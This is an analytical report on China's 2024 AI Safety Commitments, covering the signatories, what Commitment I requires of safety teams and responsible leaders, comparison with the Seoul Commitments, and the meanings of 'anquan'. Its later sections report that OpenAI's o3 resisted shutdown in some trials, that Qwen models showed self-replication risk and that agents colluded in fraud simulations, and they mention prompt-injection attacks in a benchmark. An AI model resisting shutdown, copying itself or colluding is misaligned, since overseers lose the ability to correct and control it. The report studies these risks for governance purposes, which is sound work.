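# Safety teams and responsible officers under China's AI Safety Commitments

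## The alliance, the seventeen companies and the six commitments

The AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺, "the Commitments") are a voluntary pledge issued by an industry body, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA). Seventeen Chinese companies signed it in December 2024, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek. The first of its six commitments, Commitment I, asks each company to set up a safety team or structure and to designate a leader responsible for AI safety (the Chinese word, *anquan*, also means security).

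### The alliance and the ministry behind it

The AIIA was formed in 2017 and includes leading Chinese technology firms and universities, according to New America's *Translation* (2019), an English introduction to an earlier pledge by the alliance. The AIIA's secretariat is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT).

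Published descriptions of the alliance's tie to CAICT differ slightly. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) calls the alliance a part of CAICT. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, calls it an industry body that "works closely with" CAICT. CAICT gives the clearest account in the notice that accompanied the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), which CnAISDA, a network of Chinese research institutions, issued as a follow-up to the pledge. In the notice, CAICT describes itself as the alliance's secretariat, and its president, Yu Xiaohui, appears as the alliance's secretary-general.

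The Commitments are an industry document in form and do not mention MIIT, but a think tank under the ministry wrote them. CAICT, which hosted the signing, writes in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance, that it drafted the Commitments and issued them through the AIIA. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, describes CAICT as a "non-state public institution" under the ministry.

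The companies also deal with CAICT for other reasons. It has run third-party evaluations of AI systems since 2018, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 study of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the American and British AI safety institutes. The study suggests that firms take part partly because a good score helps to sell a product. So a company with models to sell has some reason to stay on good terms with CAICT, whatever it thinks of the pledge.

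In May 2019 the AIIA published a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline in the AI industry. Singer (2025) argues in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that this pledge and related recommendations from CAICT-led working groups became the foundation for Chinese regulation of recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. He does not trace which clauses carried over, so this is his interpretation of the sequence. If he is right, signatories of the 2024 text had reason to expect that similar rules would follow it.

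The China AI Industry Alliance released its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) in December, but sources differ on the day. Concordia AI gives 24 December and does not tie the signing to any conference or ceremony. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies that holds an English copy, gives 1 December, which looks like a placeholder for the month. CAICT's own accounts give only the month.

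### Who signed

The AGORA copy lists the signatories under literal translations of their registered Chinese names, several of which an English reader would not recognise.

| Name in the English copy | Everyday name | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (China) | Alibaba | E-commerce, cloud, Qwen models |
| Beijing Baidu Network Technology | Baidu | Search, Ernie models |
| Beijing Volcano Engine Technology | Volcano Engine | ByteDance's cloud arm |
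| Beijing Megvii Technology | Megvii | Computer vision |
| Beijing Zero One Everything Technology | 01.AI | Language models |
| Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research | DeepSeek | Language models |
| Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology | Zhipu, now Z.ai | Language models |
| Fourth Paradigm (Beijing) Technology | 4Paradigm | AI software for businesses |
| Huawei Technologies | Huawei | Telecoms equipment, chips, cloud |
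| iFlytek | iFlytek | Speech recognition, language models |
| Ant Technology Group | Ant Group | Payments and finance |
| 360 Security Technology | 360 | Cybersecurity |
| Shanghai SenseTime Intelligent Technology | SenseTime | Computer vision, language models |
| Shanghai Xiyu Technology | MiniMax | Multimodal models, chatbots |
| Shenzhen Tencent Computer Systems | Tencent | Social media, games, cloud |
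| China Telecom Artificial Intelligence Technology | China Telecom's AI subsidiary | Telecoms |
| China Mobile Communications Group | China Mobile | Telecoms |

The registered names matter because they may affect which parts of a company the commitments cover. China Mobile signed as a group, but China Telecom signed through a subsidiary, and ByteDance signed only through its cloud arm, Volcano Engine. Commitment I concerns teams "within the enterprise", so on a strict reading it covers Volcano Engine, and it is unclear whether it reaches the parent company's consumer products, such as the chatbot Doubao.

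The seventeen signatories do not include some well-known developers, such as the language-model start-ups Moonshot AI, Baichuan and ModelBest. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, and in January 2025 it released a reasoning model that Singer ranked beside DeepSeek's. The three companies' absence does not obviously reflect indifference to AI safety. According to Concordia AI, their chief executives all spoke about it at a Beijing conference in June 2024, and Baichuan's compared human-level AI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction. The chief executive of Zhipu, which signed in December, also spoke about safety there. The state-backed laboratories that build models, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, did not sign either. Even so, Concordia AI judged that the signatories included most of the major Chinese developers.

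By January 2026, CAICT counted 22 signatories, up from seventeen at the start. Its report does not name the five newcomers, so a firm missing from the original list may have signed later. According to the report, eighteen companies disclosed in July 2025 how they carry out the pledge, so at least one of them was not among the original seventeen.

### What the six parts contain

Each commitment is a short paragraph. In outline, a signatory promises to:

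- **Commitment I:** set up a safety team or structure, designate a responsible leader, and manage risk from development through deployment.
- **Commitment II:** test models before each release or update, including by red-teaming (having specialists attack the system to find its weaknesses), with extra attention to large models in fields such as healthcare, finance and law.
- **Commitment III:** protect training data against poisoning, meaning deliberate corruption, and encrypt and restrict access to business and user data.
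- **Commitment IV:** monitor the hardware and software that AI systems run on, test them for vulnerabilities, and keep an emergency response procedure.
- **Commitment V:** publish its safety measures and tell the public what its models can do, where they fall short and what risks they carry.
- **Commitment VI:** research the risks of frontier applications, such as AI agents and robots, and share the findings.

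The signatories call this "industry self-regulation". They declare themselves "subject to the oversight of all stakeholders", but the text names no overseer and sets no deadline, no penalty for a company that does nothing, and no procedure for removing a signatory. A different part of the state has binding control over public chatbots. Under rules from July 2023, developers must register these systems, and the cyberspace authorities must approve each one first.

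CAICT later supplied some of what the text lacks. It asked signatories to send implementation details by 15 March 2025, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they use for safety evaluation. It also pointed them to two American examples, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. Concordia AI took this follow-up as a sign of serious intent. Its view deserves some weight, though Concordia had already worked with CAICT, running a joint call for examples of good safety practice in March 2024.

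Singer emphasizes the ministry's role. He argues that Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities, and that MIIT's backing gives the promises more weight than a purely private pledge would have. This plausibly explains why companies signed, but it is a weaker reason to expect that they complied. Neither MIIT nor CAICT has stated any consequence for breaking the pledge. CAICT also has an interest in the pledge's success, because it drafted the text, collects the answers and reports on progress. It thanks four signatories, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, for their help with the January 2026 report.

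### The Seoul Commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul Commitments, are voluntary promises that AI developers including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories agree to publish a safety framework that defines which severe risks are intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below the framework's thresholds.

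Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original sixteen. On 7 February 2025 the news service MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI had joined, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic AI. CAICT counts twenty signatories as of September 2025, which matches the original sixteen plus those four. Unless a company withdrew, no other Chinese company had joined by then. Three of the seventeen have therefore made both sets of promises.

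The Chinese and Seoul commitments overlap a good deal, and Singer thinks Seoul directly inspired the Chinese text because some of the language is identical. Both include red-teaming, transparency and internal structures for safety. The Chinese text goes further on data and infrastructure security and includes a line on open-source releases, an area where Chinese developers are strong. It has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop when a risk threshold is crossed. Singer suggests that Beijing may have found such red lines too restrictive at a time when it wanted AI to lift the economy. As far as outside observers can tell, Seoul's more demanding terms have not produced more compliance. Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed at Seoul had fulfilled their commitments, which is a reason not to treat a signature on either list as strong evidence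 of compliance.

### The 2025 Framework

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT's president led the launch of an expanded version, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework ("the 2025 Framework"). Representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Center for Information Industry Development, another body under MIIT, presented it with him.

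They did so in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions whose main function is to represent China in international discussions. Its founding members are universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks, and include no companies.

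This has caused some confusion over who is bound by the new text. Elmgren and colleagues described it as a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent". In a comment under their article, a reader called that highly misleading, because the Framework was only a plan for future work and companies had not yet signed it. The reader seems to be right about the signatures. CAICT's notice lists the institutions that presented the Framework but no company that signed it, so nothing can be inferred about DeepSeek from its absence. The claim that the Framework is only a plan is less convincing, since the text describes itself as a code of conduct and is still written as a pledge. CAICT said it would work with "signatory companies" to put the Framework into practice through disclosures and testing, but did not say whether they would need to sign again.

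The Framework has seven parts. The first five closely follow the 2024 version, and Commitment I, which calls for a safety team and a designated leader, is repeated almost word for word. The sixth, on frontier research, adds the misuse of AI in high-risk settings but drops a passage that asked companies to assess bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. CAICT's summary presents this revision as an addition on preventing frontier risks and does not make the removal clear. The seventh part is new and covers international cooperation on AI safety, public education and skills training.

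## What the first commitment asks a company to set up

Commitment I asks a company for four things: a safety team or organisational structure, a designated responsible leader, specialists who assess AI risks and govern safety, and risk baselines backed by risk management from development through deployment.

The Chinese and English versions differ in ways that affect what a company has to do. The Chinese wording below comes from the 2025 Framework, and the English from the China AI Industry Alliance's pledge of December 2024. The pledge very probably had the same Chinese wording, because Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter issue on the Shanghai conference where the Framework appeared, reported that the first five commitments had not changed.

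| Chinese | Literal meaning | Published English |
|---|---|---|
| 设置安全团队或组织架构 | Set up a safety team or organisational structure | "Establish safety teams or organizational structures" |
| 内部设有专业团队 | Have a specialist team in-house | "establish specialized teams" |
| 明确安全负责人 | Make clear who is responsible for safety | "Designate leader responsible for AI safety and security" |
| 符合实际需求的安全风险基线 | Safety risk baselines that fit actual needs | "realistic safety risk baselines" |

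### The team and its specialists

Commitment I does not strictly require a company to create a new safety team. The word "or" (或) lets the company rely instead on an organisational structure, such as a committee with members from the legal, engineering and product departments.

The next sentence also requires a specialist team that carries out risk assessment and safety governance. The two sentences fit together a little awkwardly, but the most natural reading is that the company must have AI risk specialists somewhere and may decide whether they form their own unit or work inside a wider structure. Concordia AI's English summary describes this part of the pledge as a promise to allocate resources to dedicated safety teams. That goes further than the text, which does not mention resources or require the team to be dedicated.

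For these specialists, the Chinese text uses the verb 设有, roughly "to have in place", while the English uses "establish". A company whose specialists had assessed AI risks since 2020 would meet this element on the day it signed. A company can therefore comply fully with Commitment I without changing anything after December 2024.

### The responsible leader

The Chinese term translated as "leader", 安全负责人, means only the person responsible for safety. An English reader may take "leader" to mean a senior executive, but 负责人 can describe anyone from a chief executive to the head of a small team. The verb before it, 明确 ("to make clear" or "to specify"), appears again at the end of Commitment I, where the company has to make clear its processes for identifying and handling risks.

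The Chinese phrase also lacks the word "AI". The drafters presumably meant a person responsible for AI safety, since the same sentence deals with AI risk assessment. But a company that already had a head of security could argue from the Chinese wording alone that it had met this element before it signed. That argument is much harder to make from the English version.

### The baselines

A baseline (基线) is a minimum standard, and "realistic" is a loose translation of the phrase that describes it. "Realistic" suggests a standard that the company can reach, but the Chinese requires one that fits "actual needs", without specifying whose. A company that sells a customer-service chatbot could set a baseline that covers only banned content and leaks of customer data, and fairly claim to have met its needs.

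CAICT also lets each company decide how high to set its baseline. In a January 2026 research report, it advises developers to set safety goals according to their AI's intended purpose and to decide how much risk they will accept, because that decision also shapes their business plans. Two signatories could therefore adopt very different baselines and both comply.

### What Commitment I leaves out

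The text has nothing on several points that largely determine how much influence a safety leader has:

- the leader's rank, and whom the leader reports to
- independence from the managers who build and sell the models
- any power to delay or stop a release
- the number of staff and the size of the budget
- a deadline for setting up the team or designating the leader
- publication of the leader's name

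The most serious of these gaps is probably that the commitments give nobody the power to stop a release. Commitment II requires tests before each release or update, but assigns nobody to decide what happens when a model does badly. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and the developer cannot take them back. Commitment I requires only "appropriate" safety measures for open-source releases.

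Commitment IV, on infrastructure, is more exact about responsibility than the first commitment. It requires an incident procedure with "clear accountability assignments". The Commitments have no equivalent requirement for decisions about whether a model is safe enough to release.

Commitment V comes closest to requiring companies to publish the leader's name, since in it companies promise to disclose their safety governance measures. The leader's identity could count as one of those measures, but the text does not list it, so a company that designates a leader and keeps the name private has not clearly broken the pledge.

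CAICT recommended a more demanding design in a separate report on AI risk governance, also from December 2024. It advised companies to form a dedicated risk team under a core responsible person, with sub-groups for work such as legal compliance and security technology. The report ranks risks by comparing their severity with the level of risk the company can accept. Where severity far exceeds that level, the risk has high priority, and the company should give it a special team and budget. If such a risk would seriously affect a particular use and the company cannot reduce it soon, CAICT advised the company to consider delaying or cancelling deployment.

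Commitment I contains neither the budget nor the advice to delay. A short pledge cannot include everything in a manual, and different people at CAICT may have written the two documents. But the drafters had probably considered both points, and more likely left them out so that a state telecoms group and a small start-up could both sign. Some of the detail may come later in an industry standard for managing AI risk. According to its January 2026 report, CAICT is leading work on this standard, which includes specific requirements on how companies organise themselves.

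### How the Seoul text handles the same matters

The nearest equivalent to Commitment I is Paragraph VI of the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in which companies agree to develop and continuously review "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to the work.

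| | Commitment I | Seoul Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| People | A designated leader and a specialist team | Roles and responsibilities, with no single leader |
| Resources | Not mentioned | "Sufficient resources" |
| Limits on risk | Baselines that fit actual needs | Thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable |
| If a model crosses the limit | Not mentioned | No development or deployment, in the extreme case |
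| Systems covered | AI in general | The most capable general-purpose models |
| Deadline | None | A published framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 |

The Chinese text is more specific than the Seoul commitments about who is responsible. Commitment I requires a company to designate a particular person, whereas a company could satisfy the Seoul text by spreading responsibility over several committees. Commitment I also covers companies that don't build frontier AI, such as Megvii if it made only computer-vision systems. Seoul's definition of frontier AI would exclude such a firm.

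The Seoul commitments are more specific about what the staff are for. The roles and resources serve a defined task, which is to keep severe risks below thresholds that the company has set in advance. The company must explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close its models come to the thresholds. "Sufficient resources" is vague, but an outsider could at least ask whether a company has enough staff to run those assessments. Commitment I sets no fixed task against which to measure the size of a team.

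A company could write its "baseline" under the Chinese commitments to function like a threshold under the Seoul commitments, but nothing obliges it to do so or to hold back a model that falls short.

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI made both sets of promises, so the Seoul terms apply to them as well as the Chinese ones. Zhipu seems to have partly met the Seoul terms. A comparison table by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists Zhipu's safety framework as published and being implemented. This fits poorly with Elmgren and colleagues' judgement that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul Commitments, unless "fulfilled" means fully implemented.

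### Singer's case that the Chinese text came from Seoul

Singer claims that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text, based mainly on their similar content and wording. Both cover red-teaming, transparency and internal structures, and he notes that both also include promises to research risks and to use AI on large social problems.

As evidence, Singer writes that Beijing tends to launch a home-grown initiative shortly before it joins an international one, because policy ideas in China need visibly Chinese roots to last. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit in November 2023. He adds that the organisers of the Seoul Commitments had approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, so some of the companies may have known what the organisers wanted.

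He concedes that the Chinese text lacks the red lines in the Seoul commitments, that it goes further on data, infrastructure and open-source releases, and that Chinese industry has more explicit ties to government.

The CAICT risk report of December 2024 supports his case. It summarises the Seoul Commitments, including the risk thresholds and the promise to pause when risks are too great. So CAICT, which drafted the Chinese pledge, knew the Seoul text well but left out its central mechanism.

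The word "directly" may be too strong, however. The same CAICT report describes the voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from American companies, which also covered rigorous testing before release and sharing experience in managing risk. The similar promises in the Chinese pledge could have come from those commitments. The English version of the pledge is also probably a translation, and a translator who knew the Seoul text might have borrowed its phrases, so identical English wording is weaker evidence about the drafters than it looks. Elmgren and colleagues also write that the Chinese text closely mirrors Seoul, but this is not an independent opinion because Singer is one of the three authors. Concordia AI, which is independent of Singer, says only that the two texts have similar requirements for transparency and foundational safety research.

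The argument is also weaker for Commitment I than for the pledge as a whole. The Seoul commitments don't call for a safety team or a designated leader, but Chinese data-security law already required some companies to specify a responsible person, in nearly the same words as Commitment I. The drafters probably took the general shape of the pledge from abroad and the requirement for a designated leader from Chinese regulatory practice.

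### Three invented companies

Suppose that three companies sign the pledge and then act in different ways.

The first company has a chief data-security officer and changes her title to "head of data and AI security". It hires nobody and gives her existing staff no new work. It has met the leader element, and on the Chinese wording it arguably did before the title change. It has not met the specialist element, because her staff guard databases against leaks and do not assess the risks of models. In its January 2026 report, CAICT doubts that existing data-security management suits AI risks, and notes that the usual rules often do not cover where training data comes from or how a company cleans it. The company would comply if the officer's staff began to assess models and set baselines for them.

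The second company points to an ethics committee that meets twice a year under a vice-president. The company complies only if specialists do the work between meetings, because a committee that meets every six months would miss most updates and cannot manage risk through the whole life of a model. The committee does count as an organisational structure, which the "or" in the opening sentence allows, and the vice-president could serve as the responsible leader. A lenient reader might accept the committee alone, since CAICT's 2024 report cites ethics committees as an example of how technology companies govern AI internally.

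The third company builds a new model-safety team of ten people who test each model before release. It announces the team but names no head. This company has done the most in substance, but outsiders cannot tell whether it complies. It meets the leader element only if its management has told someone inside the company that he or she is responsible for AI safety. Commitment I does not require the company to publish that person's name.

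The third company could also comply and still achieve little. CAICT observes in its 2026 report that AI safety in large companies usually sits within one business department, although the work also involves IT, research, legal and compliance staff in other departments. Ten testers in one department may find it hard to get the others to act, and Commitment I does not give their leader a rank that would help.

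### Four findings and the evidence for them

Public evidence about a real signatory is usually thinner than in these examples. It is useful if it comes from a dated source, names a body or person, and shows that their remit covers AI models. A general privacy office or network-security department counts only if a source shows that it also deals with models. Each company's record then falls under one of four findings.

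| Finding | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| New | A dated source shows that a named body or person took on AI models after the pledge |
| Earlier | A dated source shows that a named body or person already covered AI models before the pledge |
| Claimed | The company or another body asserts that a structure exists, but the name, date or remit is missing |
| None found | No public evidence of a team, structure or leader for AI safety |

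"Earlier" is easier to establish than "new". A 2022 article describing a company's AI safety committee is enough to show that the committee is older than the pledge. A 2025 article shows only that the committee existed by then, so without a founding date or an announcement, the finding can be no stronger than "claimed". An older body that has been renamed still counts as "earlier", unless a source shows that it took on AI models only after December 2024. If the evidence for a company's leader differs from the evidence for its team, each needs a separate finding.

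CAICT's January 2026 report makes a bare claim when it says that Tencent, Alibaba and other companies have established AI safety governance organisations, without giving their names, dates or remits. It does name the bodies that Microsoft and IBM set up to govern AI, such as Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. Taken alone, this statement about Tencent and Alibaba would support a finding of "claimed" for both, and the missing details would have to come from other sources.

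A finding of "new" shows that a company created something after it signed, but not that it did so because it signed. New regulations or demands from customers could also have been the reason. Conversely, a company that knew the pledge was coming might have set up its team in November 2024 because of it, and would then count as "earlier". The cut-off applies only to the original seventeen signatories. Concordia AI names five companies that had joined by July 2025 (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) but gives no signing dates, so it is harder to separate "new" from "earlier" for these companies.

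A company with a finding of "none found" may still have a working safety team that it has described only to CAICT. Commitment I does not require a company to publish anything about its team, and CAICT collected details from the signatories directly. Private start-ups also have less reason than listed companies to describe their internal organisation in public.

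## What the word for safety covers in the commitments

Commitment I requires a safety team, but the Commitments do not define safety. The Chinese word *anquan* can refer to at least four kinds of work, and a company could set up a team for any one of them.

| Meaning of *anquan* | What a team might do |
|---|---|
| Control of unlawful content | Staff at a chatbot company write test questions on banned political subjects and check the answers before launch |
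| Cybersecurity and data security | Engineers at a cloud company look for holes in the software that runs its models, and for poisoned training data |
| Product reliability | Testers at a medical software firm measure how often an assistant invents a drug dose |
| Severe risks | Researchers test whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen, or would copy itself to another server |

These jobs need different people, and success in one is weak evidence of success in the others. A chatbot that avoids every banned subject may still leak customer records, and a reliable chemistry assistant may be more useful than an unreliable one to someone making poison.

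Official documents use the same word for all four. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), a guide from the national committee on cybersecurity standards, covers threats to "ideological security", data leaks and hallucination (a model presenting false statements as fact). It also covers AI that helps non-experts get nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and AI that tries to seize control from humans. But it offers little on loss of control. It treats this as an ethical risk, and its technical measures for ethical risks are checks against discrimination and emergency controls for AI in sensitive sectors.

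### Which meanings the text supports

Cybersecurity and data security have the firmest basis in the Commitments, because Commitments III and IV are devoted to them. CAICT's January 2026 report gives the example of Ollama, a tool for running models on one's own machines. When people used it to install DeepSeek, it by default opened a network port that required no login, so a stranger could connect remotely and take sensitive material or feed in false information.

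Commitment II supports reading "safety" as reliability. It calls for tests of large models in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, where a wrong answer can harm a customer. It also covers a model's general understanding, reasoning and decision-making. A company could include tests of dangerous capabilities under that wording, but the list of fields doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks.

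Only Commitment VI addresses severe risks. In the 2024 version, companies promised to assess "uncontrollable elements" in agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and in "embodied intelligence", meaning robots and similar machines. The phrase "uncontrollable elements" could describe an agent that resists being shut down or a warehouse robot that drops boxes. The promise concerned research, so a company could keep it by studying the problem, without changing what it releases.

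The Commitments do not mention control of unlawful content. The clause in Commitment III that reads "prevent unauthorized outputs by AI models" in English is, in the Chinese version, about business secrets, private data and files that users have uploaded, not censorship. The drafters probably did not mean to exclude content control. Public chatbots already have to pass content checks by law, so a voluntary promise would have added little.

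### What changed in July 2025

The 2025 Framework has "security" in its English title and in most of the places where Commitment I had only "safety", so a safety team became a "security and safety" team. The Chinese text uses the single word 安全 in all these places, so the new English wording adds nothing to what companies committed to. The wording is clumsy in one place, where 安全治理 ("safety governance") became "safety, security and governance", as if these were three activities. That looks more like a translator's substitution than a change of policy. Still, the new wording gives English readers less reason to assume that the team works on catastrophic risks.

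The revision of Commitment VI is more substantive. It replaces the passage on "uncontrollable elements" with a promise by companies to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent potential abuse in "high-risk scenarios" (高危场景).

Unlike abuse, which requires a person who wants to do harm, an uncontrollable system may do harm that nobody intended. The revision therefore strengthened the pledge on misuse, a severe risk, but removed its only words on loss of control, another severe risk. Concordia AI judged that the new version puts slightly more emphasis on frontier safety, but noted that it does not define the risks. The judgement about emphasis seems right for misuse but not for loss of control.

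The drafters may well have had weapons in mind. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned at the same Shanghai session that advanced AI could be misused in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. But his speech does not bind the signatories, and a company could reasonably treat financial fraud as its own high-risk scenario.

### The case that the pledge is about political control

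In summer 2025 Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, warned Western readers not to assume that the pledge reflects their own concerns. He was responding partly to Singer, who had read the pledge as a sign that Chinese and international developers agreed on safeguards.

His main evidence is a national standard that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, released in March 2025. The standard requires developers to filter training data and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. It lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", which include harm to national unity and social stability.

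He connects the standard to the pledge in three ways:

- Ten of the seventeen signatories contributed to the standard.
- It had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so the signatories knew about it when they signed in December.
- A company has to pass the CAC's standards before it can legally launch a model to the public.

From this he concludes that the pledge probably uses "AI safety and security" much as the standard does, to mean a Party-led effort that puts political security first.

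He also looked at sample questions that one of the bodies involved in drafting had helped to write, which treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power. When he asked three Chinese models in English for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave only statements about the government's work to preserve minority cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some programmes but also recommended government-sponsored ones.

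The argument is strong on what companies must do by law but weaker on what the pledge means, because the standard came from the CAC and the pledge from CAICT. Companies that help with both documents may use the word for safety differently in each. The chatbot answers show that signatories control political content, which few people dispute, but not whether they also test their models for weapons knowledge.

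The standard is also broader than its first item. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the final version has detailed guidance on keeping personal data and copyrighted works out of training data. In a comment on an earlier version, CSET distinguished internationally recognised risks, such as algorithmic bias, from rules specific to China's censored internet. Neither group includes weapons misuse or loss of control, so the standard does not support the severe-risk reading either.

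### The case for growing overlap

The China Media Project thought the views of two people needed more caution: Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. In their own writing, both make narrower claims than the phrase "China cares about the same risks" suggests.

In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), written four months before the pledge, Sheehan warns that *anquan* can refer to extreme risks, cybersecurity or political content, and he uses context to tell them apart. His best example is a Communist Party policy document from July 2024 that called for a system to oversee AI safety. The call appears in a section on public safety, alongside food and drug safety and biosecurity, while AI-generated content comes up in a separate section. He infers that the Party meant large-scale threats to the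 public. He adds that later official explanations gave mixed signals and that the exact risks remained unclear.

Sheehan also describes senior scientists who take catastrophic risk seriously, such as Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In March 2024 Zhipu's chief executive joined Yao and others in signing a statement on red lines for frontier AI. But Sheehan observes that China's leading AI companies had published relatively little safety research, and that most of the country's safety research came from universities. This is the most important point in his article for understanding the pledge, because companies, not universities, signed it.

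Clark (2025), in *LLM bias; China cares about the same safety risks as us*, bases his headline on a single paper from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which tested about twenty Chinese and Western models. He found "almost a 1:1 overlap" between the risks in the paper and those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report on for their own models. These risks include cyberattacks, biological and chemical hazards, manipulation and self-replication. Clark notes that the paper doesn't test for loyalty to Party doctrine, although he says many Chinese companies do.

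Some of the results concern signatories' models. The laboratory found the greatest risk of uncontrolled self-replication in Alibaba's Qwen models. In a simulation of agents colluding to commit fraud, collusion was most common with a DeepSeek model. So Chinese researchers test signatories' models for severe risks, but from outside the companies. Clark's evidence is about what Chinese scientists study, so it cannot establish what a safety team at Alibaba or DeepSeek does.

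Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), written after the China Media Project's article, comes close to combining the two views. It examines a second version of the TC260 framework, from September 2025, whose contributors included Alibaba and Huawei. This version has more on weapons and recommends "circuit breakers" for AI systems in extreme situations. But the framework is not binding, and Sheehan and Singer write that control of political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules and that this is unlikely to change.

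The China Media Project is right about which meaning of "safety" has legal force, and Sheehan is right that official and scientific concern about severe risks has grown. These claims are compatible. Neither source has direct evidence about the work of company safety teams, so a signature on the pledge is not evidence that a company works on severe risks.

### The AI Safety Benchmark

The AI Safety Benchmark, which the pledge's drafters run themselves, is a better guide to what they mean by safety. It is a joint project of CAICT, the AIIA and more than 30 other organisations. CAICT reports that it has over a million test items and more than 20 methods of attack, such as prompt injection, which hides instructions in the material a model reads. Its original categories were content, data security and ethics.

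| Round | What CAICT tested |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | A broad first round that included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity" |
| Last quarter of 2024 | Nine multimodal and seven language models under attack |
| First quarter of 2025 | Hallucination only |
| July 2025 | Fifteen models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, including the safety of their coding |
| June and July 2026 (planned) | Coding models, development platforms, AI smartphones and security agents, among others |

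Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, examined the early rounds in ChinAI's *Abandoned?* and concluded that the benchmark was shrinking. He partly withdrew this in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) because he had missed the coding tests. The two unusual categories from April 2024 may have covered only what a model writes about power or humanity, although they sound like tests for loss of control. Hostile writing doesn't show that a model can act on it, and a capable agent could cause harm without writing anything hostile.

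In the July 2025 results, two of the fifteen models were rated high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". "High risk" probably concerns mainly code. CAICT describes a coding test of more than 15,000 items that uses attack prompts to get malicious instructions out of a model. This is the part of the benchmark closest to a severe risk, since a model that readily writes attack code could help criminals. But the test falls well short of checking whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack.

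Other findings concern content and reliability. ChinAI reports that a joint test by CAICT and Ant Group found sensitive material in 6% of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model. All fifteen models in a hallucination test had error rates above 10%, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

In 2025 CAICT reorganised the benchmark into version 2.0, with five dimensions: content, protection, application, scenario and frontier (前沿). The word "frontier" suggests severe risks, but CAICT's written description does not explain which tests belong there. The 2026 announcement does not make this clear either. According to ChinAI, CAICT invited companies to register for tests planned for June and July, and said it would then issue certificates and publish results. None of the tests Ding picked out concerns weapons. One measures "coding autonomy", which could be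 relevant to loss of control if it measures how much an AI system can do unaided.

CAICT's description in its January 2026 report favours a narrow reading. It presents the benchmark as a content-safety test that helps companies respect compliance "red lines", which in that passage are rules about acceptable output, not dangerous capabilities that should stop a release. CAICT discusses tests of dangerous capabilities separately and gives only foreign examples: METR, an American evaluator, and the Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

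CAICT knows about these risks, since the same report describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in seven of 100 trials. But the report's outlook lists the authenticity of AI-generated content among the priorities for the short and medium term, and treats AI that surpasses human intelligence as a matter for the distant future.

### What a team must cover to bear on severe risks

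The Shanghai laboratory's risk framework, which Concordia AI co-wrote, gives a usable Chinese list of severe risks and sets red lines and early warning signs for them. Concordia AI lists the risks as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion. Concordia also runs a public monitor that scores 47 models on a similar set of risks, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*.

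A company team would not have to cover the whole list. But it should meet three conditions before anyone counts it as work on severe risks:

- It tests for at least one severe harm by name, such as help with biological weapons.
- It measures what the model can do when its safeguards fail, as well as how often it refuses.
- Its results can affect whether or how the company releases the model.

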